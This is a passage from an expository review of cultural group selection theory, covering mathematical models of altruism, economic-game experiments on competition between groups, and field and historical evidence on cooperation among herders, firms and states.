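where *β* measures how strongly people respond to differences in payoff. The formula closely resembles the one for conformity, because payoffs that reward the local majority have much the same effect as a tendency to copy it. Group size does not appear in it. At *m* = 0.02, FST is 0.8 if *βs* is 0.2, and the groups become alike if *βs* is 0.04 or less. The settings printed with the 500-group simulation give a *βs* of 0.05, and hence an FST of only 0.2 in large groups, so they are probably a misprint. The settings of the paper's 50-group simulation do give 0.8.

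Copying is therefore strong or weak only relative to mixing. Lehmann and Feldman's model of conformity has the most mixing possible, so if helpers happen to form a majority in one group, they scatter before the group can benefit from keeping the habit of helping.

### Which assumptions fit the evidence

Both sides' mathematics can be right, since they start from different assumptions. Two empirical questions are whether people copy success quickly compared with the rate of mixing between groups, and whether cooperative norms, once common, benefit those who follow them. A further question is whether members of large groups resemble one another because they learned from a few leaders, as Lehmann and colleagues suggested.

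Evidence from a Fijian village counts against the leader model. Joseph Henrich and James Broesch asked 146 of the village's 210 residents whom they would consult about fishing, yams and medicinal plants. If people learn from those they would consult, two villagers had a 3% to 5% chance of having learned from the same person. In the model, this corresponds to copying the leader only about one time in five. Boyd and colleagues add that four million Kamba in East Africa share a language and many beliefs, which they could hardly have learned from a handful of people.

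Proponents of cultural group selection point to the boundary between Romance and Germanic languages, which still lies roughly where the Roman advance stopped two thousand years ago, although many people have crossed it. This is good evidence that strong local pressure can resist mixing for a long time. But a person who speaks the wrong language has difficulty in every conversation, while someone who shirks a communal duty may get away with it. However, much of the evidence for fast copying comes from studies of innovations, which people often adopt because they benefit personally.

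Some customs differ little between groups. Robert Ross and Quentin Atkinson cite a study of nine indigenous peoples of Taiwan in their commentary on *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2016). The nine peoples differed about a tenth as much in their folk songs as in their genes, the reverse of what Bell and his colleagues found for neighbouring nations. Boyd and colleagues would expect this of customs that people can ignore without any disadvantage. The Taiwanese result is therefore compatible with their model, but it is a reason not to assume that every learned trait varies more between groups than genes do.

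The Lehmann models refute the general claim that culture favours altruism. They most weaken the "maladaptive" version of cultural group selection, which requires strong conformity to keep people from abandoning altruism as they copy those who are more successful. The "normative" version still holds where norms reward compliance and groups mix slowly. Boyd and colleagues concede that the rival models may apply to differences between bands or villages of the same people, or to a period before humans had self-enforcing norms.

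### Whether group selection is only another description

Stuart West, Claire El Mouden and Andy Gardner argued more generally in 2011 that selection between groups is inclusive fitness described in another way, so it is not a separate explanation of altruism.

The algebra supports these objections when payoffs are additive. The threshold from Beheim and Bell's standard case, FST > *c*/*b*, is Hamilton's rule with FST as the relatedness. Competition between groups therefore cannot make selection favor strict altruism when relatedness is too low, because low relatedness and small differences between groups are equivalent.

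Boyd and colleagues accept this equivalence and use the two terms interchangeably. But it does not show that groups never competed. If a clan that punishes cowards defeats one that doesn't, and the losers scatter, a theorist can describe the result in either framework, but must still explain what made the clans different and why one of them won.

The dispute is harder to settle when payoffs are not additive. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, hunting hare earns 2, while hunting stag earns 5 if the partner also hunts stag and nothing otherwise, so both the cost and the benefit of hunting stag depend on the partner. Defenders of Hamilton's rule can still calculate an average cost and benefit by fitting a straight line to everyone's payoffs. If partners meet at random and a share *p* of the population hunts stag, the average cost is 2 − 5*p* and the average benefit to the partner is 5*p*.

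| Share hunting stag | Average cost to the hunter | Average benefit to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Hunting stag thus counts as altruism when 30% of people do it and as mutual benefit when 50% do. Defenders of the rule can say that it is still correct because it gives the right direction of change in both cases. Critics answer that, because its costs and benefits change with the make-up of the population, the rule describes an outcome that someone has already worked out by other means. The criticism seems fair, but it applies equally to multilevel accounting, whose terms also change as a behaviour becomes more common.

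A related problem appears in Boyd and colleagues' own model. When copying is strong and people learn from all groups at random, a group-beneficial norm stays in the group where it began, even if it meets the condition for spreading under weak copying. That condition averages over all groups, so a norm can meet it even though people in every other group lose by adopting the norm.

Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, studied a population without groups. People meet at random in pairs, and a cooperator gives up *c* so that the partner gains *b*. Each person then learns from someone of the same generation, who is the partner with probability *α* and otherwise a random member of the population. If their habits differ, the learner adopts the other person's with probability *T*.

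A rare cooperator nearly always meets a free-rider. The free-rider receives *b* and then, with probability *αT*, copies the cooperator, so the benefit helps to raise the children of someone who now cooperates. The cooperator has lost *c*, but with probability *T* becomes a free-rider, and the loss then reduces the number of free-riders' children. Cooperation therefore spreads if

*c* < *b* × *αT*/(1 − *T*).

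With *α* = 0.5 and *T* = 0.4, the benefit must be more than three times the cost. Cohen and colleagues interpret the fraction as cultural relatedness, but it can be larger than 1, which ordinary relatedness cannot, so the resemblance to Hamilton's rule is partly a matter of form. If one habit is easier to pick up than the other, the condition no longer fits the usual form of the rule. Without any link between interacting with people and learning from them (*α* = 0), cooperation can spread just because it is easier to pick up, whatever the size of the benefit.

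This supports the idea that culture can favour cooperation where genes cannot, though in this case culture does so without competition between groups. The arrangement may also be unstable, because where cooperators and free-riders coexist, selection in the model weakens the link between dealing with people and learning from them, and cooperation declines.

The equivalence between inclusive fitness and group selection does not by itself refute any of the three versions of cultural group selection. It rules out the claim that group competition can produce strict altruism without relatedness, but the "normative" version does not depend on that claim. According to Richerson and colleagues, the objection from West and his co-authors also seems to rest on the view that culture is only a means by which evolved minds produce behaviour. If that view is right, natural selection should have shaped people's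 minds to reject norms that harm them.

### Genes that resist costly norms

Cultural success and reproductive success sometimes coincide. Lehmann and colleagues cite a study in which Australian Catholics had 40% higher reproductive fitness than Australians without a religion, so their religious practices could spread from parents to children. But people can also copy a norm whose followers raise fewer children. A gene that made people reject such a norm would become more common.

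According to *Why humans might help strangers*, El Mouden and her co-authors concluded in 2014 that cultural group selection would give people a harmful tendency to copy altruism only under very restrictive conditions. They expected genetic evolution to oppose costly norms and curb any such tendency. Jean-Baptiste André and Olivier Morin have also disputed the assumption that people copy others even when doing so lowers their own fitness.

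The argument depends on how long selection has to act. Suppose that a norm reduces its followers' reproduction by 5% and that 1% of people carry a gene whose only effect is to make them ignore it. In a simple calculation, half the population carries the gene after about 90 generations, or 2,200 years. If the norm reduces reproduction by 1%, this takes about 11,400 years. A norm can spread much faster than that, even through the defeat of groups at the median rate in New Guinea. A single costly norm could therefore remain common for centuries before genes for ignoring it spread, but throughout human evolution, selection would have acted against a general habit of copying costly norms.

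Lehmann and Feldman modelled a gene that makes people copy their group's leader. In very large groups, the benefits of altruism did not noticeably help this gene spread, and it disappeared if copying the leader reduced fitness at all. But when copying the leader raised fitness by 5% for some other reason, the gene spread from 1% of the population, and altruism then spread too. This was in groups of 1,000, where helping reduced the helper's fitness by 0.1 and gave the group a benefit of 0.5. Altruism can therefore spread along with a way of learning that is useful for other reasons. However, the model does not include a gene that makes people copy the leader in hunting but not in self-sacrifice, and El Mouden's argument predicts that such a gene would spread.

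Richerson and Boyd's defence, that making exceptions takes more mental effort than it saves, is hard to test. People do seem able to make exceptions, since *Why humans might help strangers* cites experiments in which participants copied others when it benefited them rather than blindly. In Baum and Richerson's experiment, students stopped punishing when it became expensive, even where most of the previous group had advised them to continue. Punishing cost the students cents and did not affect how many children they had, so the experiment does not measure selection on genes, but it does suggest that people assess a costly custom before they adopt it.

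A better reply appeals to punishment. In the earlier table of enforced norms, a lone violator lost about 3, whether or not the norm was useful. If such losses also reduce reproduction, a gene for ignoring norms does worse than a gene for obeying them. Richerson and colleagues similarly argue that learned rules change the selection pressures on genes. This reply works only if somebody enforces the norm and is not put at a serious disadvantage by doing so.

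El Mouden's argument is therefore strong against the "maladaptive" version, which depends on blind copying. It is weak against the "normative" version, because selection would not favour resistance to a norm that benefits those who obey it. It partly undermines the "mechanism-neutral" version. Members can gain by making sacrifices for a group whose fate they share, but selection should favour resistance when the group's survival does not benefit them or their relatives enough to make up for the sacrifice.

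### Generosity as a by-product of repeated dealings

Volunteers in experiments often give money to strangers they will never meet, even when nobody can find out who gave what. Some supporters of cultural group selection attribute this to competition between groups. Evolutionary psychologists have suggested that it comes from a mind that evolved for other circumstances, as does the tendency to fear snakes more than cars.

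In one form of this idea, human ancestors almost never had one-off encounters, so people have no suitable response to them. This is doubtful, because foragers probably traded and feuded with strangers. People also adjust their behavior to circumstances. They help relatives more than others, cooperate more when someone is watching, and cooperate less when they know a game is about to end.

In 2011, Andrew Delton and his co-authors proposed a version of this objection that does not require ancestors who never met strangers. They argued that people could seldom be certain they would not meet someone again, and that mistaking a future partner for a stranger did more harm than the opposite mistake. Suppose that being kind to someone means a loss of 1 if the two never meet again and a net gain of 9 if they become lasting partners. Kindness is then beneficial on average whenever the chance of meeting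 again is above 10%. A mind that works this way will often be generous to people it never meets again. It will also be less generous when another meeting looks unlikely, so evidence that people adjust their generosity in this way does not count against the proposal. However, the proposal relies on reciprocity working well between repeated partners, and the 2024 models by Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues cast doubt on this.

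In another commentary on Richerson and colleagues, Max Krasnow and Delton applied the by-product argument to culture more widely. They borrowed George C. Williams's example of a herd of fast deer, which is also a fast herd. Running fast helps individual deer escape predators, so the herd's speed can be explained without selection between herds. Krasnow and Delton argued that apparent benefits to human groups may likewise be side effects of abilities that benefited individuals. People who evolved to respond to threats from stronger individuals will also respond to a police force, although no police existed when that response evolved. They complained that after 30 years cultural group selection had explained facts that everyone already knew, such as the existence of language, punishment and religion, but had made no new predictions that researchers had confirmed.

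The complaint about predictions is reasonable. In the example of the police, however, an evolved response to threats may explain why people obey an existing force, but not why one society's police protect the public while another's rob it. Individuals may have designed the protective force for their own benefit, as Smith argues about rules in general. A group may also have copied it from a successful neighbour or imposed it after a victory. Krasnow and Delton accept that cultures change, and they are right that change alone is not evidence of group selection.

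Mistakes about whether people will meet again also explain little about cooperation that a community enforces. A Turkana warrior who considers deserting has a reason to stay without making any such mistake, because his companions can fine or beat him when he gets home. The "normative" version would be unaffected if every gift to an anonymous stranger in a laboratory were a by-product.

The by-product argument is more damaging to theorists who take laboratory generosity as evidence that group competition made people altruistic. Their theory predicts kindness towards members of one's own group and often hostility towards outsiders. *Why humans might help strangers* points out that a volunteer has no particular reason to think an unknown player belongs to the same group. In ordinary life, a person one will never meet again is more likely to be an outsider. Generosity in these games is therefore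 hard for cultural group selection to explain too, unless volunteers assume that the other players are people like themselves.

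## Experiments on competition between groups

Many volunteers in economic games give more when their group faces a rival, as they might if competition between groups helped to make people cooperative. The result is hard to interpret, however, because competition can raise cooperation in two ways. Suppose that the members of one group contribute an average of 5 out of 20 to a common project, and the members of another contribute 15. The first way is selection between groups: if the less cooperative group breaks up and a copy of the other replaces it, the overall average rises from 10 to 15, although nobody has changed how much they give. The second is a flexible response to the situation: if everyone in both groups sees a rival and gives 5 more, the average also rises to 15, but the increase may end when the rival goes away.

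### Games with a rival group

Most of the experiments use the public goods game, the game with a common pot that the Hadza and the Californian students played. Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, had 192 Finnish students play it in groups of four. Each student received 20 units of money per round, and the experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally among the group. A player who put in one unit therefore lost half a unit, while each of the other three gained half a unit.

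The same students also played ten rounds with competition. After dividing the pot, the experimenters paired groups at random, compared their total earnings and moved twice the difference from the poorer group to the richer one. Each unit a player contributed now returned another half unit to that player at the rival group's expense, so contributing made no difference to the player's own earnings.

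Over ten rounds the students earned an average of 333 units with competition and 251 without. They would have earned 200 if nobody had contributed and 400 if everybody had contributed everything, so they gave about two thirds of their money with competition and a quarter without. Contributions stayed nearly constant with competition but fell from round to round without it, as they usually do in this game.

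Each unit a player gave brought their three groupmates one unit apiece, took half a unit from each of four rivals and left the giver no worse off, so a slight preference for one's own group would be enough to make someone contribute. Puurtinen and Mappes chose these payoffs to show that competition can align a person's interests with the group's. They formed new groups at random every round, and no group died out, so the rise in contributions was a flexible response by the players.

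The students also reported 14 points more anger, on a 100-point scale, towards groupmates who gave less than they did, and about 5 points more guilt when they earned more than the others. They could not punish anyone, so the anger brought them no advantage in the game. Puurtinen and Mappes suggest that people have emotional mechanisms that promote cooperation during conflict between groups. But someone who withholds money when giving it costs nothing has a weaker excuse than someone who would lose by giving, and this may explain part of the extra anger.

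Rebers and Koopmans kept the private cost of contributing the same whether or not a group had a rival. They recruited students in Amsterdam to play online in groups of six, and gave each student €2 to keep or contribute. A contribution brought all six members 60 cents each, so the contributor lost €1.40. In the competitive version, these payments came from a €43.20 bonus that two groups shared according to how much each had contributed. Two other versions had no rival group. One paid players what they would have earned if a rival group had contributed everything, and the other paid what they would have earned if it had contributed nothing.

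In a pilot with 87 students, 70% contributed when there was a rival, compared with 38% and 36% in the versions without one. The students seem to have responded to the rivalry itself. The cost of contributing had not changed, so it cannot explain the difference. Concern for the players as a whole cannot explain it either, because whatever one group gained from a contribution, the other group lost.

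The main experiment, with 122 students, added punishment. After everyone had decided whether to contribute, players could spend 10 cents to take 30 cents from a groupmate. This time 53% contributed when there was a rival group, compared with 40% and 43% in the two versions without one, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The students spent an average of 39 cents punishing free-riders when there was a rival group and 17 cents when there was not. In every version, they spent only a few cents punishing contributors.

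The evidence for the extra punishment is weak. Once Rebers and Koopmans allowed for the fact that members of one group were reacting to the same events, the *p*-value was 0.074, above the conventional limit of 0.05. They accepted the result because they had predicted its direction. Competition mainly strengthened the link between what students expected others to spend on punishment and what they spent themselves. For every 10 cents more that students expected groupmates to spend, they spent about 5 cents more without a rival group and 8 cents more with one. Competition had no clear effect beyond this. The pattern resembles the model of coordinated punishment, in which people punish when they expect enough others to join them. However, students may also have guessed that others would do the same as they had.

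Other researchers have changed the rules of competition and still found higher contributions. *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance* (2015) lists games in which groups competed for a prize, for a higher return on the pot, or to avoid a penalty for not coming first. Majolo and Maréchal (2017), in *Between-group competition elicits within-group cooperation in children*, found a similar response among children, who could give stickers to other members of their group or to a common project.

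It is less clear that cooperation rises because there is a rival. Majolo and Romero (2018), in a commentary on *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, discuss the claim that cooperation rises as much when a group only has to reach a threshold as when it has to beat another group. If the claim is right, players may be responding to any shared goal that makes their own contribution more likely to matter. This would weaken the argument that humans evolved a special readiness to cooperate against enemies, but not the idea that competition spreads norms, because that idea does not require people to behave differently when they see a rival.

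Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, came closer to staging selection. The groups that earned least became "extinct", meaning that their members could no longer play. In one comparison version, players only learned how other groups were doing. In another, the least successful individuals dropped out instead of whole groups. Contributions were very high when groups could die out. But extinction both removes groups that contribute little and gives everyone else a reason to contribute more, so the survivors' average contribution does not show how much of it is due to selection.

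### Trust among workers

Firms compete for much longer than laboratory groups, and they sometimes die out. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, used firms to test cultural group selection. They measured cooperativeness with a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted. People's answers partly reflect how trustworthy they have found others and partly how trustworthy they are themselves.

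In a draft of the paper, Francois and his co-authors matched 614 US workers surveyed in 2004 to their industries, and measured competition by the share of sales that did not go to the 50 largest firms. Workers in more competitive industries were more trusting. When that share was 30 percentage points higher, the proportion who said that people can be trusted was about 6 points higher. The relationship held after allowing for personal characteristics and working conditions, but trusting people might still have preferred more competitive industries.

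From the 1970s, American states lifted restrictions on bank branches at different times. Credit became easier to obtain, and more firms opened and closed. Trust did not change much in the first three years after a state's reform but then began to rise. The estimates imply an average increase of 1.6 percentage points per year. The delay is consistent with firms with poor norms gradually failing, though slow learning would also produce it. Easier credit may also have affected trust in other ways, such as by making people more secure.

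Francois and colleagues used German survey data that followed 6,447 workers in private firms over time, with questions about trust in 2003, 2008 and 2013. About a quarter of the five-year comparisons involved someone who had moved to another industry. People who moved to a more competitive industry tended to become more trusting, and those who moved to a less competitive one tended to become less trusting. The trust of people who stayed in the same industry hardly changed on average. Higher incomes did not explain the pattern, and people whose trust had recently risen were no more likely to move to competitive industries.

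Because individuals changed after they moved, this is good evidence that competitive industries do more than attract trusting people. It is weaker evidence for selection among firms. Uncooperative firms in these industries may have already failed, with newcomers learning the norms of the survivors. Alternatively, managers and workers in every firm may cooperate more when competitors threaten their jobs. The data match workers to industries, not individual firms, so they do not show whether the firms that closed had worse norms than those that survived.

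To examine learning, Francois and colleagues had volunteers in Paris play a public goods game in pairs. Each player had €10 per round, and the experimenters increased contributions by half before dividing them equally. In the competitive version, a pair received its share of the pot only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair. Partners and rivals changed after each of the 19 rounds.

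The rule makes cooperation self-sustaining. If everyone contributes €10, everyone receives €15. Someone who then gives nothing keeps their €10 but loses the shared money because their pair falls behind its rival. Without a rival, the same person would end up with €17.50. Under this rule, any smaller contribution, including nothing, is also self-sustaining as long as everyone gives the same amount.

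The table compares the experiments. The second and third columns show how much a player loses by contributing one unit of money. For the Paris game, the last two columns refer to the last ten rounds.

| Game | Loss without a rival | Loss with a rival | Cooperation without a rival | Cooperation with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puurtinen and Mappes | 0.50 | 0 | 26% of money | 67% of money |
| Rebers and Koopmans, pilot | 0.70 | 0.70 | 36–38% of players | 70% of players |
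| Rebers and Koopmans, with punishment | 0.70 | 0.70 | 40–43% of players | 53% of players |
| Francois and colleagues | 0.25 | depends on the rival pair | 21% of money | 59% of money |

After the Paris game, 67% of those who had faced rivals gave a trusting answer to the survey question, compared with 51% of those who had not. Players whose partners happened to contribute more later contributed more themselves and became more trusting. Generous rivals raised trust just as much as generous partners did, even though they made a player more likely to lose, which suggests that the effect was not simply gratitude for extra money. Francois and colleagues conclude that players were learning how cooperative other people are.

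Francois and his co-authors regard this kind of learning as consistent with cultural group selection, and it could explain how a new employee picks up a firm's norms. In the experiment, however, no pair died out or copied a more successful one. Competition made contributing worthwhile, some players contributed, and others saw this and followed. With selection among firms, those that failed to develop such habits would also disappear.

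### Two forces that may need each other

Efferson and colleagues simulated that further step for groups of people, and looked for signs of its effects in Papua New Guinea. Their simulations have 40 groups of 24 people, who play a game in pairs. Each player has an endowment of 1. One player gives the partner any part of it, and the gift doubles in value. The partner then makes a return gift, which also doubles. People inherit a rule that determines their opening gift and how they respond to their partner's latest gift.

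Some people are escalators, who give back more than they received until both partners give everything. Others are de-escalators, who give back less until both partners give almost nothing. Ambiguous reciprocators, as Efferson and colleagues call them, respond to a small gift with a larger one and to a large gift with a smaller one. If they answer a gift of 0 with 0.2 and a gift of 1 with 0.8, for example, two of them will settle at 0.5 each.

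When members of a group met 100 times and groups did not compete, escalators often took over at first. But once everyone gives everything, no one receives a smaller gift, so escalators' responses to smaller gifts can drift over the generations without affecting payoffs. Some escalators then become too lenient. Suppose a player gives 0.10 less than before and the partner responds by giving 0.04 less. Since gifts double, the player saves 0.10 but loses only 0.08. If the partner had given 0.06 less, the player would have lost 0.12. Ambiguous reciprocators, who give a little less than everything, can therefore spread among lenient escalators. De-escalators then displace them, and cooperation collapses.

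Competition between groups did little better at producing cooperation when people met only once. Cooperation within groups evolved only if three conditions all held: a third rather than two thirds of each group's members moved away each generation, the richer group was very likely to win, and people moved before playing rather than after. People who move after playing take their gains with them, so a cooperative group may be no richer than its rival by the time the two compete. A winning group can also end up next to a group descended from it, and because the two are equally cooperative, neither has an advantage when they compete.

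When people met repeatedly and groups also competed, cooperation evolved under many more conditions, including some in which two thirds of each group moved away. Repeated meetings let cooperative groups sustain their high payoffs, and competition favoured these groups over those in which cooperation had collapsed. This form of equilibrium selection worked even though only about 4% to 7% of the variation in strategies lay between groups, which is close to the average cultural FST of 0.08 between neighbouring countries. A low FST is therefore a less serious problem for the theory if something else already makes cooperation nearly self-sustaining within groups.

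Efferson and colleagues simulated 50 populations under each of 936 combinations of assumptions, so the result does not depend on one convenient combination. But the simulated people inherit their strategies and do not copy their neighbours or enforce norms. The model shows what competition between groups can add to reciprocity, without requiring the groups to differ in culture.

The combined model also predicts that people today will open generously and escalate with members of their own group, but open with small gifts and de-escalate with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues tested this with the Ngenika and the Perepka, two groups of horticulturalists in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, who live about 30 kilometres apart and largely beyond the reach of the state. Participants played the same game once, in roughly 70 pairs, judging by the reported statistics. Each player had 5 kina,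 about half a good day's wage for a labourer. Players knew their partner's group but not who the partner was. The second player said in advance how much to return for each gift the first player might make.

The results matched the prediction. First players gave considerably more to partners from their own group. Second players tended to return more than they had received from members of their own group and less than they had received from outsiders. Neither of the simpler models reliably produced this combination. Nobody in either group remembered any hostility between the groups, so the players were not retaliating for past conflict.

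Many theories predict that people will favour their own group, so it is more telling that players de-escalated with outsiders instead of giving nothing. Even de-escalation is less distinctive than it seems, because in the model, dealings with outsiders affect people's success so little that their responses to generous outsiders partly drift. The model therefore explains de-escalation more as a lack of strong selection than as a useful strategy. The players may also have learned how to treat strangers from their parents or neighbours, whatever competition took place in the distant past. The experiment would be more convincing if other societies, especially ones with different histories of conflict, showed the same pattern.

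### People who have lived through war

War exposes people to far more severe competition than experimenters could arrange. In the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) brought together nearly 20 studies with surveys and experiments from more than 40 countries. People exposed to wartime violence tended to cooperate more locally afterwards. For example, they participated more in community life and behaved more generously in experiments.

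The pattern appears in so many countries that it is unlikely to be an accident of one war, but its cause is less clear. Exposure to violence is not random, and people who survive and stay may differ from those who die or flee. People who have lost their homes or savings may also need their neighbours more.

Bauer and colleagues found some indication that war especially strengthens cooperation within the in-group, but they did not consider this settled. Much of the evidence concerns local cooperation, such as joining village committees, and does not show whether people treat outsiders better or worse after a war. If cooperation increases only within the in-group, a more united community could be more willing to fight again.

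The studies also measure changes in people's behavior within their lifetimes, rather than the spread of a winner's norms by conquest. A person whose village was attacked might cooperate more whether their side won or lost. Such a change resembles the flexible response in the games, although survivors may later teach their children the habits they acquired.

Comparisons between societies could capture these longer-term effects, but there is little evidence so far. Rebers and Koopmans cite a project in which Frank Marlowe and his co-authors ran economic games in 12 societies. People in two of the societies were relatively willing to punish, and the researchers suggested that recent warfare was the reason, but the two societies could easily have something else in common that explains it.

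### Norms that outlast the players

A flexible response to rivals might be a product of past competition between groups. If groups whose members rallied in wartime survived more often, people today may have inherited or learned the tendency to rally. But theories about individuals predict the same behaviour, because someone who depends on a group for safety has a selfish reason to help when the group might not survive. Rebers and Koopmans accept that results like theirs cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour.

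They also point out that only one kind of group selection, direct conflict, gives people a reason to behave differently when a rival group appears. If a cooperative norm spreads because its followers raise more children or because neighbours copy it, its followers should keep to it whether or not they face a rival. An experiment that found no effect of competition would therefore not refute cultural group selection in general.

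Behavior after competition ends is more informative, since cooperation should last in the "normative" version of the theory but weaken in the "mechanism-neutral" one. In half of the sessions run by Puurtinen and Mappes, students played first with competition and then without it. Average contributions without competition were low across the two orders of play, which suggests that ten rounds of competition did not establish a lasting habit of cooperation. But these students had new groupmates every round and could not talk to or punish them, so they had little chance to form a norm.

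Earlier experiments have included most of what a better test would need. Baum and Richerson had groups of students advise their successors, but the groups did not compete. In an experiment by Eckel and colleagues, unsuccessful groups died out and their members left the game. A new experiment could combine these designs by replacing each losing group with newcomers who receive advice from the winners. In a comparison condition, the newcomers would receive advice from a randomly chosen group. Players in both conditions would face the same threat of extinction, so if cooperation rose faster with advice from the winners, the difference would be due to selection. The students would still arrive with norms learned elsewhere, and a few generations of an hour or two each would be far too short to reveal any effect on genes.

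## Evidence from living societies and from history

The Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana are herders who live side by side on the dry savanna of northern Kenya. In the dry season, they move their animals to the same pastures and wells. Sometimes they agree to share. At other times they raid each other, and the winners take livestock and may drive the losers off the best land. In one Turkana area, raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men.

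Handley and Mathew studied these four peoples in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* to test the prediction that, over time, competition should extend people's duties to strangers about as far as their shared culture. If one population forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows the same rule, while a neighbouring population only forbids stealing from relatives, the first population loses less to theft, so competition should favour its rule.

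To measure culture, Handley and Mathew asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about raiding, crime, family life, cooperation and customs that mark group membership. To measure cooperation, they told them 16 short stories in which a character could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock, and asked whether the character had acted rightly. Each participant heard about only one kind of stranger, such as a member of their own clan, of another clan of the same people, or of a different people.

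Culture differed little between clans of the same ethnic group, or between the territorial sections into which the Turkana divide their grazing land. FST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 for pairs of these groups and from 0.087 to 0.215 for pairs of ethnic groups. Under the additive rule, competition between the two most different ethnic groups could spread a norm whose benefit was about five times its cost. Between clans or sections, the benefit would have to be at least 17 times the cost.

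Approval of cooperation fell as FST rose, with an increase from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halving the predicted chance that someone would endorse the cooperative act. When Handley and Mathew calculated FST separately for each kind of norm, differences in raiding norms had by far the strongest association with cooperation. They regard this as further support for the theory, because conduct in battle helps determine which group gets livestock and land.

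Turkana norms discourage raids on nearly a million other Turkana, most of whom any one herder will never meet, which is consistent with the prediction. The prediction would have failed if people had helped only their own clan, as they might if cooperation depended on kinship and acquaintance, because culture hardly differs between clans. It would also have failed if they had been equally willing to help everyone, regardless of culture.

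### Other explanations for the herders' answers

The answers are opinions about stories, and a herder who approves of sharing a well may still refuse to share one in a drought. Opinions are a reasonable measure of norms, but they do not show how strictly people enforce those norms. Approval was highest for sharing relief food with a hungry woman and helping an injured man get to hospital, and lowest for trusting a stranger to sell a cow in town and bring back the money.

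A more serious limitation is that the study hardly compares one foreign people with another. Most stories about outsiders did not name the stranger's people, so Handley and Mathew assigned the same FST, the average for the six pairs of peoples, to everyone who heard one of these stories. The steep decline in approval therefore comes mostly from the difference between participants who heard about their own people and those who heard about an unnamed other people. Nearly every theory predicts that difference, and it does not show whether herders are more willing to help a foreign people whose culture is closer to their own.

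Only some of the Rendille were asked about a named people, the Samburu, and their answers went against the prediction. Members of both Rendille clans endorsed cooperating with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although they are culturally closer to other Rendille. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few and militarily weak, so they depend on the friendship of the Samburu, and their elders may have shaped the norms to suit. This explanation is plausible, but norms shaped by elders would be the kind of deliberate design that Smith proposes as an alternative to group competition.

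The Borana were the most willing to help members of other ethnic groups. Handley and Mathew point to the influence of Islam, which encourages more general giving, and suggest that religious communities may be competing on a larger scale than ethnic groups. They may be right, but the theory becomes very hard to refute if researchers can choose the relevant group after seeing whom people help.

Geography is difficult to separate from culture because groups that live farther apart also differ more in their norms. The correlation between distance and FST is 0.93, so they share about 86% of their variation. Handley and Mathew found no significant effect of distance once they controlled for culture. They add that differences in raiding norms, the best predictor of cooperation, correlate less strongly with distance (0.63). This is a fair reply to the suggestion that people simply help those who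 live nearby, but a history of raids may have made two peoples both less willing to help each other and less alike in their views on raiding.

People may also find it easier to deal with those who follow the same rules. Handley and Mathew reply that someone who only needs to coordinate has no reason to cheat, whereas the characters in their stories had to give something up. That answers the simplest version of the objection, but shared rules also help people know what a stranger owes them in return and whom to complain to if the stranger doesn't provide it.

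Handley and Mathew argue against the design account that if people simply adopted rules that benefited them, they would have banned raids on other peoples too. Herders know how many men die in these raids, and elders sometimes try to negotiate treaties, yet the prevailing norms still encourage raiding. However, a people can punish its own raiders but not its neighbour's. If the Turkana alone stopped raiding, they would capture no more livestock but would still lose their own animals to others. Self-interested rule-makers could therefore fail to make peace even without selection between groups.

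Comparisons of larger numbers of societies also leave several explanations open. *Games and enculturation* (2021) examines the traditional games of Austronesian-speaking peoples, mainly in Southeast Asia and the Pacific. The odds that a game was cooperative rather than competitive were more than twice as high among peoples who often fought other groups, and less than half as high where members of the same group often fought one another. War may have made cooperation within the group more valuable, but a people could adjust its games to war without displacing another group.

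Claessens and Kyritsis (2022), in *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries*, tested the idea that people cooperate more where they can easily leave bad partners and find better ones. They combined a measure of this freedom with surveys of about 27,000 people in 27 countries and 55,000 people in 32 countries. They found little evidence that people with more choice of partners were more generous, trusting or willing to act together. This weakens one alternative explanation for differences between nations, but it is only indirect support for cultural group selection because it does not show that competition between groups produced those differences.

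### Which societies expanded

Historical records have the advantage of showing which groups grew. Currie and Mace (2009), in *Political complexity predicts the spread of ethnolinguistic groups*, found that languages cover larger areas when their speakers have more complex political organisation. If such organisation gave groups no advantage over their neighbours, the area of a language might have depended only on the environment and how far people had to move to find food. But a people who already share a language over a wide area may find it easier to build a state, so the correlation does not show which came first.

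Such comparisons also include only peoples whom someone has documented. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* (2020) reports that researchers could match only 1,284 of 7,627 language areas with information about traditional political organisation. The comparisons leave out small peoples whom a neighbour absorbed before anyone documented them, although these are the losers in the competition the theory proposes.

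A group can expand without its members being better off. Complex societies usually have deeper social divisions, and their elites take taxes or tribute from everyone else. Currie and Mace wrote that researchers still needed to find out whether the advantages of belonging to a successful group outweigh these losses. A norm can be group-beneficial because it makes the group stronger in competition, even if it leaves most members worse off. An empire's success is therefore not necessarily evidence that its members cooperated willingly.

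Recent work suggests that war has no single effect on how societies treat people. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* (2025) measures inequality by house size and conflict by fortifications, although some peoples fight without building fortifications. In *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, Basava (2025) compared 73 societies and found little or no evidence that a society's size or centralisation was related to how indiscriminately it killed enemies. Indiscriminate killing was not strongly related to territorial expansion either. This is not strong evidence against cultural group selection, because the theory does not clearly predict whether conquerors do better by killing their enemies or by taxing them.

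### A simulation of war and empire

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) tested whether competition in war could explain where large states arose. Its simulation divides Africa, Europe and Asia into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres, and each farming square starts as an independent state. The community in a square may have institutions that help large populations hold together, such as a professional bureaucracy. Communities lose these institutions much more easily than they gain them. If they lost an institution 19 times as easily as they gained it, for example, only 5% of communities would have it without war.

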